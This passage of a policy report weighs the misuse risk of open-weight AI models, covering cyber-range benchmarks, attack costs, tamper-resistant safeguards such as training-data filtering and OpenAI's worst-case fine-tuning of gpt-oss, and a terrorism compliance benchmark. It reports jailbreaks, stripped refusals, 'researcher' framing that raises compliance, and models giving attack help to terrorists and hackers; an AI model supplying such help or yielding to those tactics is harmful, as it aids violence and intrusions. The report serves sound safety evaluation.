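CAISI combines many benchmarks to avoid depending on any one. Its method comes from item response theory, a way of scoring exams that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each test-taker together. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model 200 points behind has odds about 3.2 times lower (the square root of ten), so it succeeds 24% of the time on tasks where the leading model succeeds half the time. The gap in months is the time since the trend line for American models passed the open-weight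 model's score. K3's place on the scale is especially uncertain because UK AISI / CAISI had to estimate it from ExploitBench alone.

#### The token limit

A model's score also depends on how long the tester lets it work. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. If AISI had stopped the runs there, GLM-5.2 would have matched a closed model four months older, but with the full 100 million tokens it matched only one almost seven months older.

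A higher token limit could widen or narrow the gap. AISI found that performance on its ranges was still rising at 100 million tokens, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Models that keep making progress, open or closed, would benefit most from a higher limit. The short-task results look more robust. When AISI repeated that comparison with all 96 tasks in its collection and 50 million tokens per task, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

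Testers could also spend the same amount on each model. A full run with Opus 4.6 cost $85, which would buy roughly 185 million tokens from GLM-5.2 or 7 billion from V4-Pro. Equal spending might be a fairer comparison for attackers with limited money, although a model that has stalled may gain nothing from more tokens.

#### The choice of release date

The gap of four and a half months for K3.1 Pro is measured to 23 October, when the model became available on Moonshot's own service. People could download the weights 12 days later, and measuring to that date makes the gap close to five months. The download date is the better one to use when considering self-hosting, while the October date is better when considering attackers who were willing to use Moonshot's service.

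The choice of date for the closed model can matter more. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April, two months before it released Mythos 5. If Mythos Preview could have done as well on the new ranges, the gap would be more than six months. Developers also have closed models for some time before releasing them, so the gap between the models inside leading laboratories and those anyone can download is longer than any of these figures.

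#### The pace of progress

Closed models' lead in ability can grow even if open-weight models stay the same number of months behind. AISI estimates the length of the tasks that leading models can finish on their own with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, as Yellow reports. If open-weight models follow the same path five months later, then at the slower pace closed models can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as open-weight models can, and at the faster pace about 2.1 times as long.

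For defenders, faster progress means that each month of delay puts more new abilities within attackers' reach. AISI concluded in December that the gap had stayed broadly the same, but that openly available models had become more capable at cyber tasks.

### What ranges leave out

None of these ranges has active human defenders, so nobody investigates a suspicious login or disconnects an infected machine, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. At a company with a competent security team, an intruder that tries hundreds of commands on unfamiliar machines might soon be caught and shut out. AISI has not measured how much such a team would reduce a model's success rate.

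The simulated networks are also simpler than many real ones. They have no cloud services, and AISI planted attack routes in The Last Ones and both versions of Doing Life. In The Last Ones, the model starts with access that a real intruder would have to gain first. Martin quotes AISI's warning that neither version of Doing Life "necessarily shows a model could compromise a well-defended network".

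Many small organisations, however, have no security team, and an alarm that nobody notices has much the same effect as no alarm. UK AISI / CAISI concluded from K3's one complete attack that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had initial access. That conclusion fits the evidence, but K3 failed in the other nine runs.

The tests may also understate what open-weight models can do. In July, AISI said that its setup probably underestimated them slightly, because it had not searched for the instructions and settings that work best for each model. Attackers can do that search themselves, fine-tune the model on examples of successful attacks, or build better software around it, as Provos did with commercial models to reproduce findings from Mythos. Such software would improve closed models too, but their developers can monitor and restrict their use.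 Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can keep improving it, so its score at release is better read as a minimum.

The ranges also test models without human attackers, so they give little evidence about which kinds of attacker would benefit most. A skilled criminal could step in when the model stalls at step 11, and the two might get much further together than either would alone. A novice might not know how to connect the model to a target. Testers would have to compare people working with and without the model to measure uplift, which is what a model adds to an attacker's ability beyond search engines and existing tools.

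### The cost of an attack in tests

The open-weight models were cheaper in July, and V4-Pro was dramatically so. AISI compared costs on the short tasks that both models in a pair had solved every time, using the developers' advertised prices:

| Models compared | Closed model, per task | Open-weight model, per task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

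A full run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones would cost $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5. V4-Pro's low price would suit an attacker trying simple attacks on many targets, but it is less useful for a long intrusion, where the model made little progress. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

Faisal reports that K3.1 Pro's successful attacks in December cost about $42 each. That figure appears to exclude failed attempts, which an attacker would also have to pay for. If failures cost as much as successes, each success would cost $140 on Doing Life, where K3.1 Pro succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and $420 on the advanced version, where it succeeded in 1 of 10. The true figures could be higher, because a failing model may keep working until it runs out of tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on the much harder Zero Energy cost an estimated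 $50 in computing, according to Thesis9.

Even $420 is small next to the proceeds of one successful extortion, so token prices would deter few criminals. However, these prices are for a hosted model. The hardware to run K3.1 Pro unobserved costs $100,000 or more. Spread over thousands of attacks, that might also be little per attack, but the buyer has to raise the money before the first one.

### When open-weight models may match Astra

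GPT-6 Astra was available by 24 October, when Franzen compared K3.1 Pro with it. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one that can solve Zero Energy should appear by late February 2027 with a four-month lag, or by late May with a seven-month lag.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has made a similar forecast. Martin quotes its view that abilities now found only in the leading closed models are "likely" to become available in open-weight models in 2027. In British intelligence assessments, "likely" usually means a probability of 55% to 75%. If the NCSC meant that, it sees a substantial chance that this will take longer.

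Recent experience weakly supports the forecast. In July, AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring. By October, K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on the new ranges, so at least one developer had largely caught up on network attacks. The next step may be harder because Zero Energy requires a model to find a route that nobody planted. The forecast also assumes that developers will keep publishing the weights of their best models.

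In an earlier assessment, which looked ahead to 2027, the NCSC expected that in the near term only highly capable states would be able to use AI to its full potential in advanced cyber operations. Most other groups, it said, would almost certainly use or adapt commercial and open-source models. After GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on Zero Energy, the NCSC said that organisations must reassess their resilience now, Constantin reports.

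## Attempts to build safeguards that survive release

The NCSC thinks open-weight models are likely to match today's leading closed models at hacking during 2027. How dangerous that would be depends partly on whether developers can build protections into the weights. Monitoring, filters and account bans sit outside the weights, so they do not survive publication. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does change the weights, but AISI calls this training "often easily reversible" for anyone who has the weights.

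Refusals can work well while the developer hosts the model. The Next Web reports that SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently, whereas GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking and biology tasks. But the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, for two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can fix such weaknesses for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can fix them only in its next release.

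Some companies sell or give away filters to run beside an open-weight model. The French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. An inference provider or a school might well want it, but it doesn't stop attackers who host the open-weight model themselves, because they can choose not to install the filter.

Researchers are therefore looking for safeguards that stay in the weights and withstand attempts to remove them, a property they call tamper resistance. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make removing one burdensome enough to deter attackers.

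### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. Refusal training comes later and mostly affects how the model uses that knowledge. If the developer removes text on a dangerous subject before pretraining, the model has little knowledge of it for an attacker to recover, so the attacker has to teach it the subject.

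In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea on biology that could be relevant to weapons. To filter the training data, a simple program first searched every document for words from a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the listed words and were kept without further checks. A small model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, could then judge the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

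In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second filtering stage and discarded every document that the word list had flagged. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those for a shorter final stage of training. Many of the discarded documents must have been harmless, but the researchers accepted this to miss fewer harmful ones.

The researchers then trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on all of it. They gave the models a public multiple-choice test of harmless questions on subjects close to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, against 25% for guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a second format, which never shows the model the choices side by side. In that format the filtered models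 did no better than chance, while their results on general knowledge, common sense and reading did not suffer.

To test tamper resistance, the researchers trained the models further on text about the missing subjects. The filtered models showed substantial resistance through 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what defences added after training could withstand. Unlike those defences, the filtered models' protection also survived ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text, which a company might do to adapt a model to its own business.

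The models were originally trained on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack used. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. A gang or a state could afford far more, so the harder part for an attacker may be finding suitable text and knowing what to do with it. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, say it is unclear whether the need for training data is a serious obstacle.

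This result does not show that filtering would protect Kimi K3, for two further reasons. K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the test models, and larger models may learn a subject from fewer examples, so the filter might have to catch more. The test also measured recall of facts, whereas making a weapon takes laboratory skill and materials as well, so a low score is only indirect evidence that a model could not help.

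### Text that the user supplies later

A filtered model can still use facts it did not learn in training if they are supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, choosing questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract and hardly at all without it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract with the question. An AI agent with a search tool could fetch such text itself, so the user might not need to know which paper to look for.

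Circuit breaking, a technique applied after training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, largely prevented the models from using the supplied text. It also made filtered models more resistant to some other attacks, so filtering and circuit breaking work better together than either does alone. But no combination the researchers tried withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text.

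How much this matters depends on what the user could have done without the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find the paper, a person can use the same tool and read the paper directly, which limits the model's uplift. But the model could still help someone who finds the paper and can't follow it, since language models explain difficult text well. On the other hand, a model that never learned a field may be poor at finding the right sources in it, as people are. Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this in large models.

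The weakness would be an advantage in a closed model, because the developer could train the model without the dangerous material and then connect it to a restricted library only for vetted users, such as vaccine researchers. An open-weight developer cannot restrict access this way because it cannot control what users connect to the model.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false information, rather than only keeping it ignorant. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology texts to include errors, then mixed the results into the final stage of training. This showed no convincing benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text that merely sounded like biology helped the models guess. They had expected the method to work, and another team had earlier reported success with it on a smaller scale.

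### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer that can't make its safeguards permanent can instead assume they will fail and measure what an attacker could then do with the model. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers compared the model's biology and hacking capabilities with what people could already use, and examined how much a determined attacker could increase them after release.

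OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, data in the relevant field and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Its staff played the attacker. They took the larger of the two versions, removed its refusals and used the company's own training methods to make it as capable as they could in each field. They did not publish the resulting models.

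The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that was then one of OpenAI's best. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It also did worse than o3 at hacking, where o3 was itself well below the High level.

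The altered gpt-oss generally outperformed other open-weight models in biology, but by small margins. It scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 in SecureBio's tests when both could search the web. On most of OpenAI's own tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the release version of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public but would not substantially advance them. That finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model, though the company also considered other factors, such as how attacks might unfold.

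The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not give those models the same hostile training. The comparison with o3 may understate it, because the researchers used a version of o3 with no refusals to represent what an attacker could get by tricking the public version. If closed models resist such tricks better than this assumes, an open-weight model somewhat weaker than o3 could still give attackers something new. The result also applies to the training methods of August 2025. Anyone who kept a copy of gpt-oss can now use better methods, and OpenAI can no longer use the new results to decide whether to release the model.

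The study is still more informative than the usual count of how often a model refuses, since an attacker would start by removing the refusals. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported running this kind of test before release.

#### A weak result for filtering

The same study contains a less encouraging result about training data. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's pretraining text for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount of data it took from several biology datasets. To test the effect of the halving, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction. Gpt-oss did about as well on the biology tests as its general ability would predict.

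The finding that halving the biology text made so little difference doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model trained on half as much text about a subject has still been trained on that subject. It does show that "we filtered the training data" can describe measures of very different strength. Casper and colleagues complain that developers' documentation often omits how much data they removed, so outsiders can't tell how strong the filtering was. Wallace and colleagues inferred from the same finding that an attacker might gain little by adding more biology text.

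### Moonshot's filtering of hacking data

Moonshot tried something similar with hacking. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related material from the training data while keeping general programming tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

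Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws during training. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company attributed some of this skill to security material scattered through the general data used in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final adjustments. It attributed the rest to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages. Maier infers that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, but this is hard to reconcile with the exercises, which somebody must have included.

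To measure the effect, Moonshot used an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel and Node.js. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to run code of its own choosing on the target. Moonshot also tested a version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores for two other models:

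| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and put it behind a rival open-weight model that the unfiltered version would have beaten. But the model kept most of its improvement over K3. Its score would have risen by 57.2 points without the filtering, which prevented 9.5 points of that gain, or about a sixth. AISI used this filtered model in its December tests, in which K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks.

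Moonshot produced these figures on its own test, and the scores mean little outside it. K3 solved a third of these tasks but never achieved code execution on the 41 browser flaws in the British and American assessment, so Moonshot's test is probably easier. The difference between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is more informative, because developers rarely publish a comparison with and without a safeguard. But it describes only the model as Moonshot released it, not how much further training it would take to restore the missing 9.5 points. *Deep Ignorance* tried to answer that question for biology.

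Moonshot's aim is also permissive. The company says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Under that rule, the level of hacking ability Moonshot may publish rises each time a competitor releases a better closed model. The rule doesn't distinguish between abilities that are available to everyone and those that people can use only under a developer's supervision, which matters where that supervision is effective.

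### Why hacking is harder to filter out than biology

A likely reason for the modest effect is that attackers and ordinary programmers need many of the same skills. To fix a crash, a programmer has to find out which input causes it and what the program does to memory. Someone writing an exploit does the same work, then tries to turn the crash into control of the machine. Breaking into a network takes skills that also have innocent uses, such as operating a command line, reading documentation and keeping track of a long task. Moonshot could remove the training material labelled "security", but it was selling K3.1 Pro as a programming model and had good reason to keep the rest.

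The timing of the filtering probably also mattered. Moonshot AI built K3.1 Pro by training its earlier Kimi K3 much further, so the new model retained whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch. A developer that filtered security material from the beginning might do better than Moonshot, although that material would still overlap with ordinary programming.

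Dangerous knowledge is easier to filter out of training data in biology than in hacking. Much of what worries experts is knowledge about particular organisms and laboratory techniques, which appears in documents that a word list can find. A company can leave out most of virology and still sell a good programming assistant. According to Casper and colleagues, research so far suggests that the effects of filtering last when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as rudeness. For hacking, the whole field would be something like computing, and few customers would want a model trained without it.

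Text supplied to the model is also a bigger problem in hacking. The source code of Linux and Node.js is public, and so are descriptions of many of their known flaws. In Moonshot's test, the model was given the code and a hint, and real attackers often have both. A model that reasons well about code may need little specialist knowledge beyond what it is given.

*Deep Ignorance* tested models' factual knowledge, but some practical biology, such as working out why an experiment failed, may depend on general reasoning that filtering the training data would not remove. In OpenAI's study, gpt-oss stayed well below human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. The skill was therefore hard to add in 2025, but more capable general models might acquire it anyway. Casper and colleagues consider the effect of filtering on hacking ability an open question,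 and one company's in-house result doesn't settle it.

### What researchers still cannot do

The paper by Casper and colleagues, which four AISI researchers helped to write, lists sixteen open problems in managing open-weight models, and AISI refers developers to it. Three of the problems concern filtering training data. One is scale, because internet text comes in many languages, filters make mistakes in all of them, and a developer may learn only at the end of a long and expensive training run that the filter has failed. Another is that a model might work out dangerous knowledge from harmless material that the filter was right to keep.

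The evidence up to 2026 for defences added after pretraining is poor. Their developers often report that they withstand hostile training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attacked such defences, the best lasted only several hundred training steps. One step can cover several examples, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. The few defences that resisted more than a little training tended to damage the model's general knowledge or fluency. Nobody knows yet whether better methods would fix this or whether such defences will always leave the knowledge they target recoverable.

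That record is a reason for caution about filtering too, since the 10,000 steps reported in *Deep Ignorance* come from attacks run by the team that built the models. The team published the models, so others can run their own attacks. But the field has no agreed way to test safeguards. Researchers choose different attacks and measure effort in different units, and a defence that holds against one attack may fail against another. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the number of steps is a poor measure of how many attackers a safeguard would stop.

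Other entries on the list would withhold part of the model from users, at least for a time before full release. A developer could publish most of a model and run the remaining layers on its own servers, so that every use passed through them. This makes the model slower, because data must travel back and forth for each token, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. A developer could instead tie the model to special secure chips, which many users don't have. Or it could publish the model in encrypted form and keep the means of preparing inputs for it, but current methods handle models with tens of millions of weights, and Kimi K3 has tens of thousands of times as many.

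The last group of problems is about tracing models after release. Users who control the program that runs a model can easily stop it from adding marks to the output. Researchers can instead hide a mark in the weights, or compare two sets of weights to judge whether one descends from the other. Neither method stops an attack, but police who seize a computer with a modified model on it might learn which release it came from, and records of these cases would show which models attackers choose.

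## Terrorist misuse in benchmarks and attack records

Security agencies rarely reveal which model an attacker used, so most public evidence about terrorists and open-weight models comes from tests of whether the models comply with terrorism-related requests. Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist activity online, announced the first benchmark built for such tests in *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026). It also keeps a list of real cases in which attackers used AI.

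### What 27 models agreed to do

The benchmark's pilot run covered 23 open-weight and four closed models from companies in the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. The researchers had listed about 150 ways terrorists could misuse AI, and they tested 26 of them. Some requests stated a harmful purpose, some stated no purpose, and some claimed that the user was a researcher. The researchers graded nearly 2,500 answers, about 90 per model.

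The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15% they opened with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the content, so a count based on opening words would have overstated their safety. About a third of all answers gave an attacker usable help that is not easily found through a web search.

Two of the 27 models were versions that other people had stripped of their safety training and put online. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests, which raises the average. The news article *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) puts the overall share of usable answers at 32%. If every model received the same number of requests, and all the help from the stripped models was usable, the share for the other 25 was about 27%.

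Among models with their safeguards intact, Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, ranked safest, with a model from the Chinese company MiniMax close behind. Two models from Mistral ranked lowest. Openness did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones. The ranking is rough, because with 90 answers a model that helps 30% of the time could easily score from 21% to 39%. Four closed models are also too few to say much about closed models in general. But Falcon3's result shows that a developer can publish a model's weights and still train it to refuse about as well as the best closed model in the test.

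The test did not cover what happens after release, when anyone can remove Falcon3's refusals. A grade for a single answer also does not reflect the monitoring and account bans that supplement the refusals of a hosted model such as Claude.

When the researchers presented openly harmful requests as research, without changing the technical content, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, attributes this to safety training that teaches a model both to help legitimate researchers and to refuse attackers. The model has little except the user's word to tell them apart. The benchmark counts every compliant answer as a failure, which is harsh on requests presented as research, since some people who say they study terrorism really do. Testing requests from actual researchers as well would show how much legitimate work a stricter model would block.

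Refusals also depended heavily on the subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about how to keep a plot secret (operational security). Hadley suspects that developers trained the models on the questions they expected people to ask.

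### The comparison with web search

The researchers graded uplift by comparing each model's answers with what an attacker could have found without it. To estimate that baseline, they had an AI agent run equivalent web searches and gather what a competent person could retrieve from public sources in a similar time. For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, accuracy matters too, because even a confident answer gives no uplift if it is wrong. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about these weapons that went beyond the public information, and nine gave at least one that was detailed, accurate and practical.

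This is more informative than counting refusals, but it compares texts rather than what people can do with them. A novice may misunderstand correct instructions or fail to get the materials. The searches also leave out manuals that extremists share privately and the advice of experienced fighters, so the model may add less for a member of an organised group than for someone working alone. A model also counts among the fifteen if it gives just one bad answer.

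Hadley objects that critics look for a single decisive answer and overlook the help a model could give over a long conversation, by correcting a plotter's mistakes and encouraging someone who was hesitating. This is plausible, but the pilot can't support it, because the researchers asked one question at a time and graded one answer. They did not ask again after a refusal, try jailbreaks, use other languages or give the models tools.

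Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a floor for this reason. Persistent users would probably get more help from most models, but a longer conversation can also make a model more likely to refuse. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN published a test of ten popular chatbots, using accounts set up for 13-year-olds who appeared to be planning violence. Eight of the ten helped, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Claude withheld practical help in 49 of 72 cases. According to Gizmodo's *AI chatbots are mostly helpful when planning public acts of violence*, it declined a question about where to buy knives, citing the user's earlier questions about revenge and school stabbings. Claude might well have answered the same question if the user had asked it first.

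### A larger test of stripped models

In October, Tech Against Terrorism released results for more than 130 models, each tested on hundreds of requests. Three in five failed, but the standard was strict. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete and specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. If 100 of the requests were about such subjects, a model with a 1% chance of fully answering each one would fail about 63% of the time. The failure rate is therefore a poor measure of how much help a typical model gives.

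The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, fell from 97 points to about 3 when it lost its safeguards. Every model tested without its safeguards failed. These scores show that the models had stopped refusing, but a model with 8 billion weights still contains much less knowledge than the largest ones and is more likely to get technical details wrong.

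The researchers also found more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face that advertised uncensored or unprotected models. Many are probably copies of the same models in different sizes, and the number does not show who downloads them. Hugging Face replied that it regularly moderates content that breaks its rules, and that some of the researchers' recommendations could undermine open research. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the researchers found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models they had tested.

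### Which models appear in real cases

Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker lists public cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in an attack or plot. By July 2026 it held more than 30 cases involving at least 11 AI tools, and the organisation linked them to more than 70 deaths. Some of the attackers might have killed the same people without AI. The tracker also covers violent extremism and mass violence, so some of the cases may not be terrorism.

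The published summary does not give the number of cases that involved open-weight models, which could be zero. The count of 11 tools doesn't help, because a tool might be a company's own chatbot, a website running someone else's open-weight model, or a program on the attacker's computer.

Most of the individual cases in which reporters have named a tool involve ChatGPT. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used it to research bomb-making before the explosion at New Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025. A 16-year-old in Finland wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates in May 2025. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, separately counted at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. ICCT's *“Tell me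 how to make a bomb”* (2026) refers to the tools in the plots it analysed as chatbots, which does not show where the models ran.

The most detailed evidence about an organised group comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher with the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two factions. They said the factions used AI to help design explosive devices, repair weapons, plan attacks and review them afterwards, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Both factions had dedicated AI units. One former fighter told Juelich that foreign trainers taught commanders using a projector.

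The interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so an open-weight model probably played some part. But Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the fighters got around safeguards with jailbreaks, deceptive prompts and multiple accounts, the last of which they wouldn't have needed if they had been running the models themselves. The interviews show that a terrorist group could get help it considered valuable from hosted models, including closed ones. How much deadlier the help made its attacks remains unclear, because former members may misremember or exaggerate, and many other things affect whether an attack succeeds.

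Some Islamic State supporters appear interested in less restricted models. The Counter Extremism Project's *The risks of "uncensored" AI in the hands of terrorists* (January 2026) described a pro-Islamic State chat in which a user had reportedly asked an "uncensored AI" about explosives. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reported that Islamic State supporters had discussed "dark" language models and asked for advice on using them. Neither report establishes that anyone ran a model privately. The GNET report also described other extremists sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

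The records may undercount private use, which leaves no company logs. In Juelich's interviews, which don't depend on such logs, former fighters named only mainstream tools. That makes it less likely that Boko Haram's commanders relied heavily on private models, though it is weak evidence about lone attackers in Europe.

### Efficiency or transformation

As recently as 2025, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, Jonathan Hall, said that without more evidence of its use, the threat from generative AI was "purely theoretical", according to Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’*. Later cases show that terrorists have used generative AI, but not whether it lets them do anything they could not do before.

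Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) argue in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* that generative AI mostly makes terrorists more efficient. They judge the technology by what it can do, how easily terrorists can use it, and what effect it has. It clearly speeds up propaganda and research on targets, but terrorists could already study a site from a laptop, and a model's errors may mislead them. Unusual weapons still take skill to make and use. Al-Qaeda, for example, invested heavily in chemical and biological research in the 1990s and early 2000s but has yet to show a serious operational capability.

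AI is readily available in most places, though only 13% of people in Chad were online in 2025. AI propaganda seems to have limited effect, because more material does not bring more attention and jihadist audiences may reject religious messages written by a machine. Terrorists have usually adopted new communication technology early, but for attacks they have preferred whatever was cheap, familiar and at hand. Glazzard and colleagues also warn that spending on imagined catastrophes takes money away from ordinary counter-terrorism. They say that, despite earlier alarms about terrorist cyberattacks, nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive one to a terrorist organisation.

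Their article came out in May 2026, two months before the Boko Haram study, which weakens their claim that terrorists had used AI mainly for low-stakes purposes. The study fits better with their main argument, since better advice on weapons and tactics improves things the group already did. But Juelich told AFP, in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, that she sees something new in the step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, expects more attacks that involve AI but doubts that AI alone will make them more successful.

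Hadley accepts most of the sceptics' reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. Hadley argues that if terrorists like tools that are cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect, then a leading open-weight model without safeguards, running on private hardware, is close to ideal for them.

No single option has all of these qualities. The following entries are rough judgements based on the costs and test results above.

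| What a terrorist might want | Small stripped model on a laptop | Largest model on private hardware | Hosted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Yes | No; $100,000 or more | Yes |
| Simplicity | Some setting up | Difficult to run | Yes |
| Secrecy | Yes | Yes, though buying the hardware may attract notice | No |
| Willing help | Yes | Yes, if someone has stripped it | Often, after rewording |
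| Reliable technical advice | Limited | Better | Better |

Hadley's description fits the small model best, but Hadley applies it to the most capable ones. Hadley acknowledges that Kimi K3 is too large for an individual to run at home, but suggests that someone could host a stripped version in a permissive country for anyone with an account. This would solve the cost problem, but users would lose much of their secrecy because the operator could read their prompts and the police might infiltrate the service.

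Terrorists' actual behaviour also fits the argument poorly. Llama 3.1 8B has been available since 2024, yet most cases in which the tool is named involve large commercial services. Some of these users may not have known about the alternatives, and some private use has surely gone unrecorded. But people who share a ChatGPT subscription have accepted a risk of surveillance in return for convenience and a better model. Glazzard and colleagues point out that worries about surveillance may limit terrorists' use of AI. If so, private models would remove one obstacle, mainly for careful plotters who now avoid chatbots.

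A plotter who can get an answer from a hosted chatbot by rewording a request has little reason to set up a private model. That could change if companies became much better at recognising such requests and reporting the users. Small models would then look more attractive even if they gave worse advice, and better technical knowledge would make them more useful to terrorists.

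## Reported cyberattacks that used open-weight models

Hackers have used open-weight models in real attacks since at least July 2025. Investigators know more about these cases than about terrorist ones because they have recovered malware, chat logs and sometimes the full contents of an attacker's server. From this evidence they can often tell which model the attacker used and how the requests reached it. When they could tell how the requests reached the model, the attackers had nearly always used a company's service, as they would with a closed model.

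### Malware that sends requests to a model

On 10 July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found phishing emails addressed to government officials. An attached ZIP file, disguised as a ministry document, contained LAMEHUG, a program that steals information. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, calls it the first known malware to query a language model during an attack. The malware sent written descriptions of each task to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and got back commands to run on the victim's computer. Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that these requests went through Hugging Face's hosting service.

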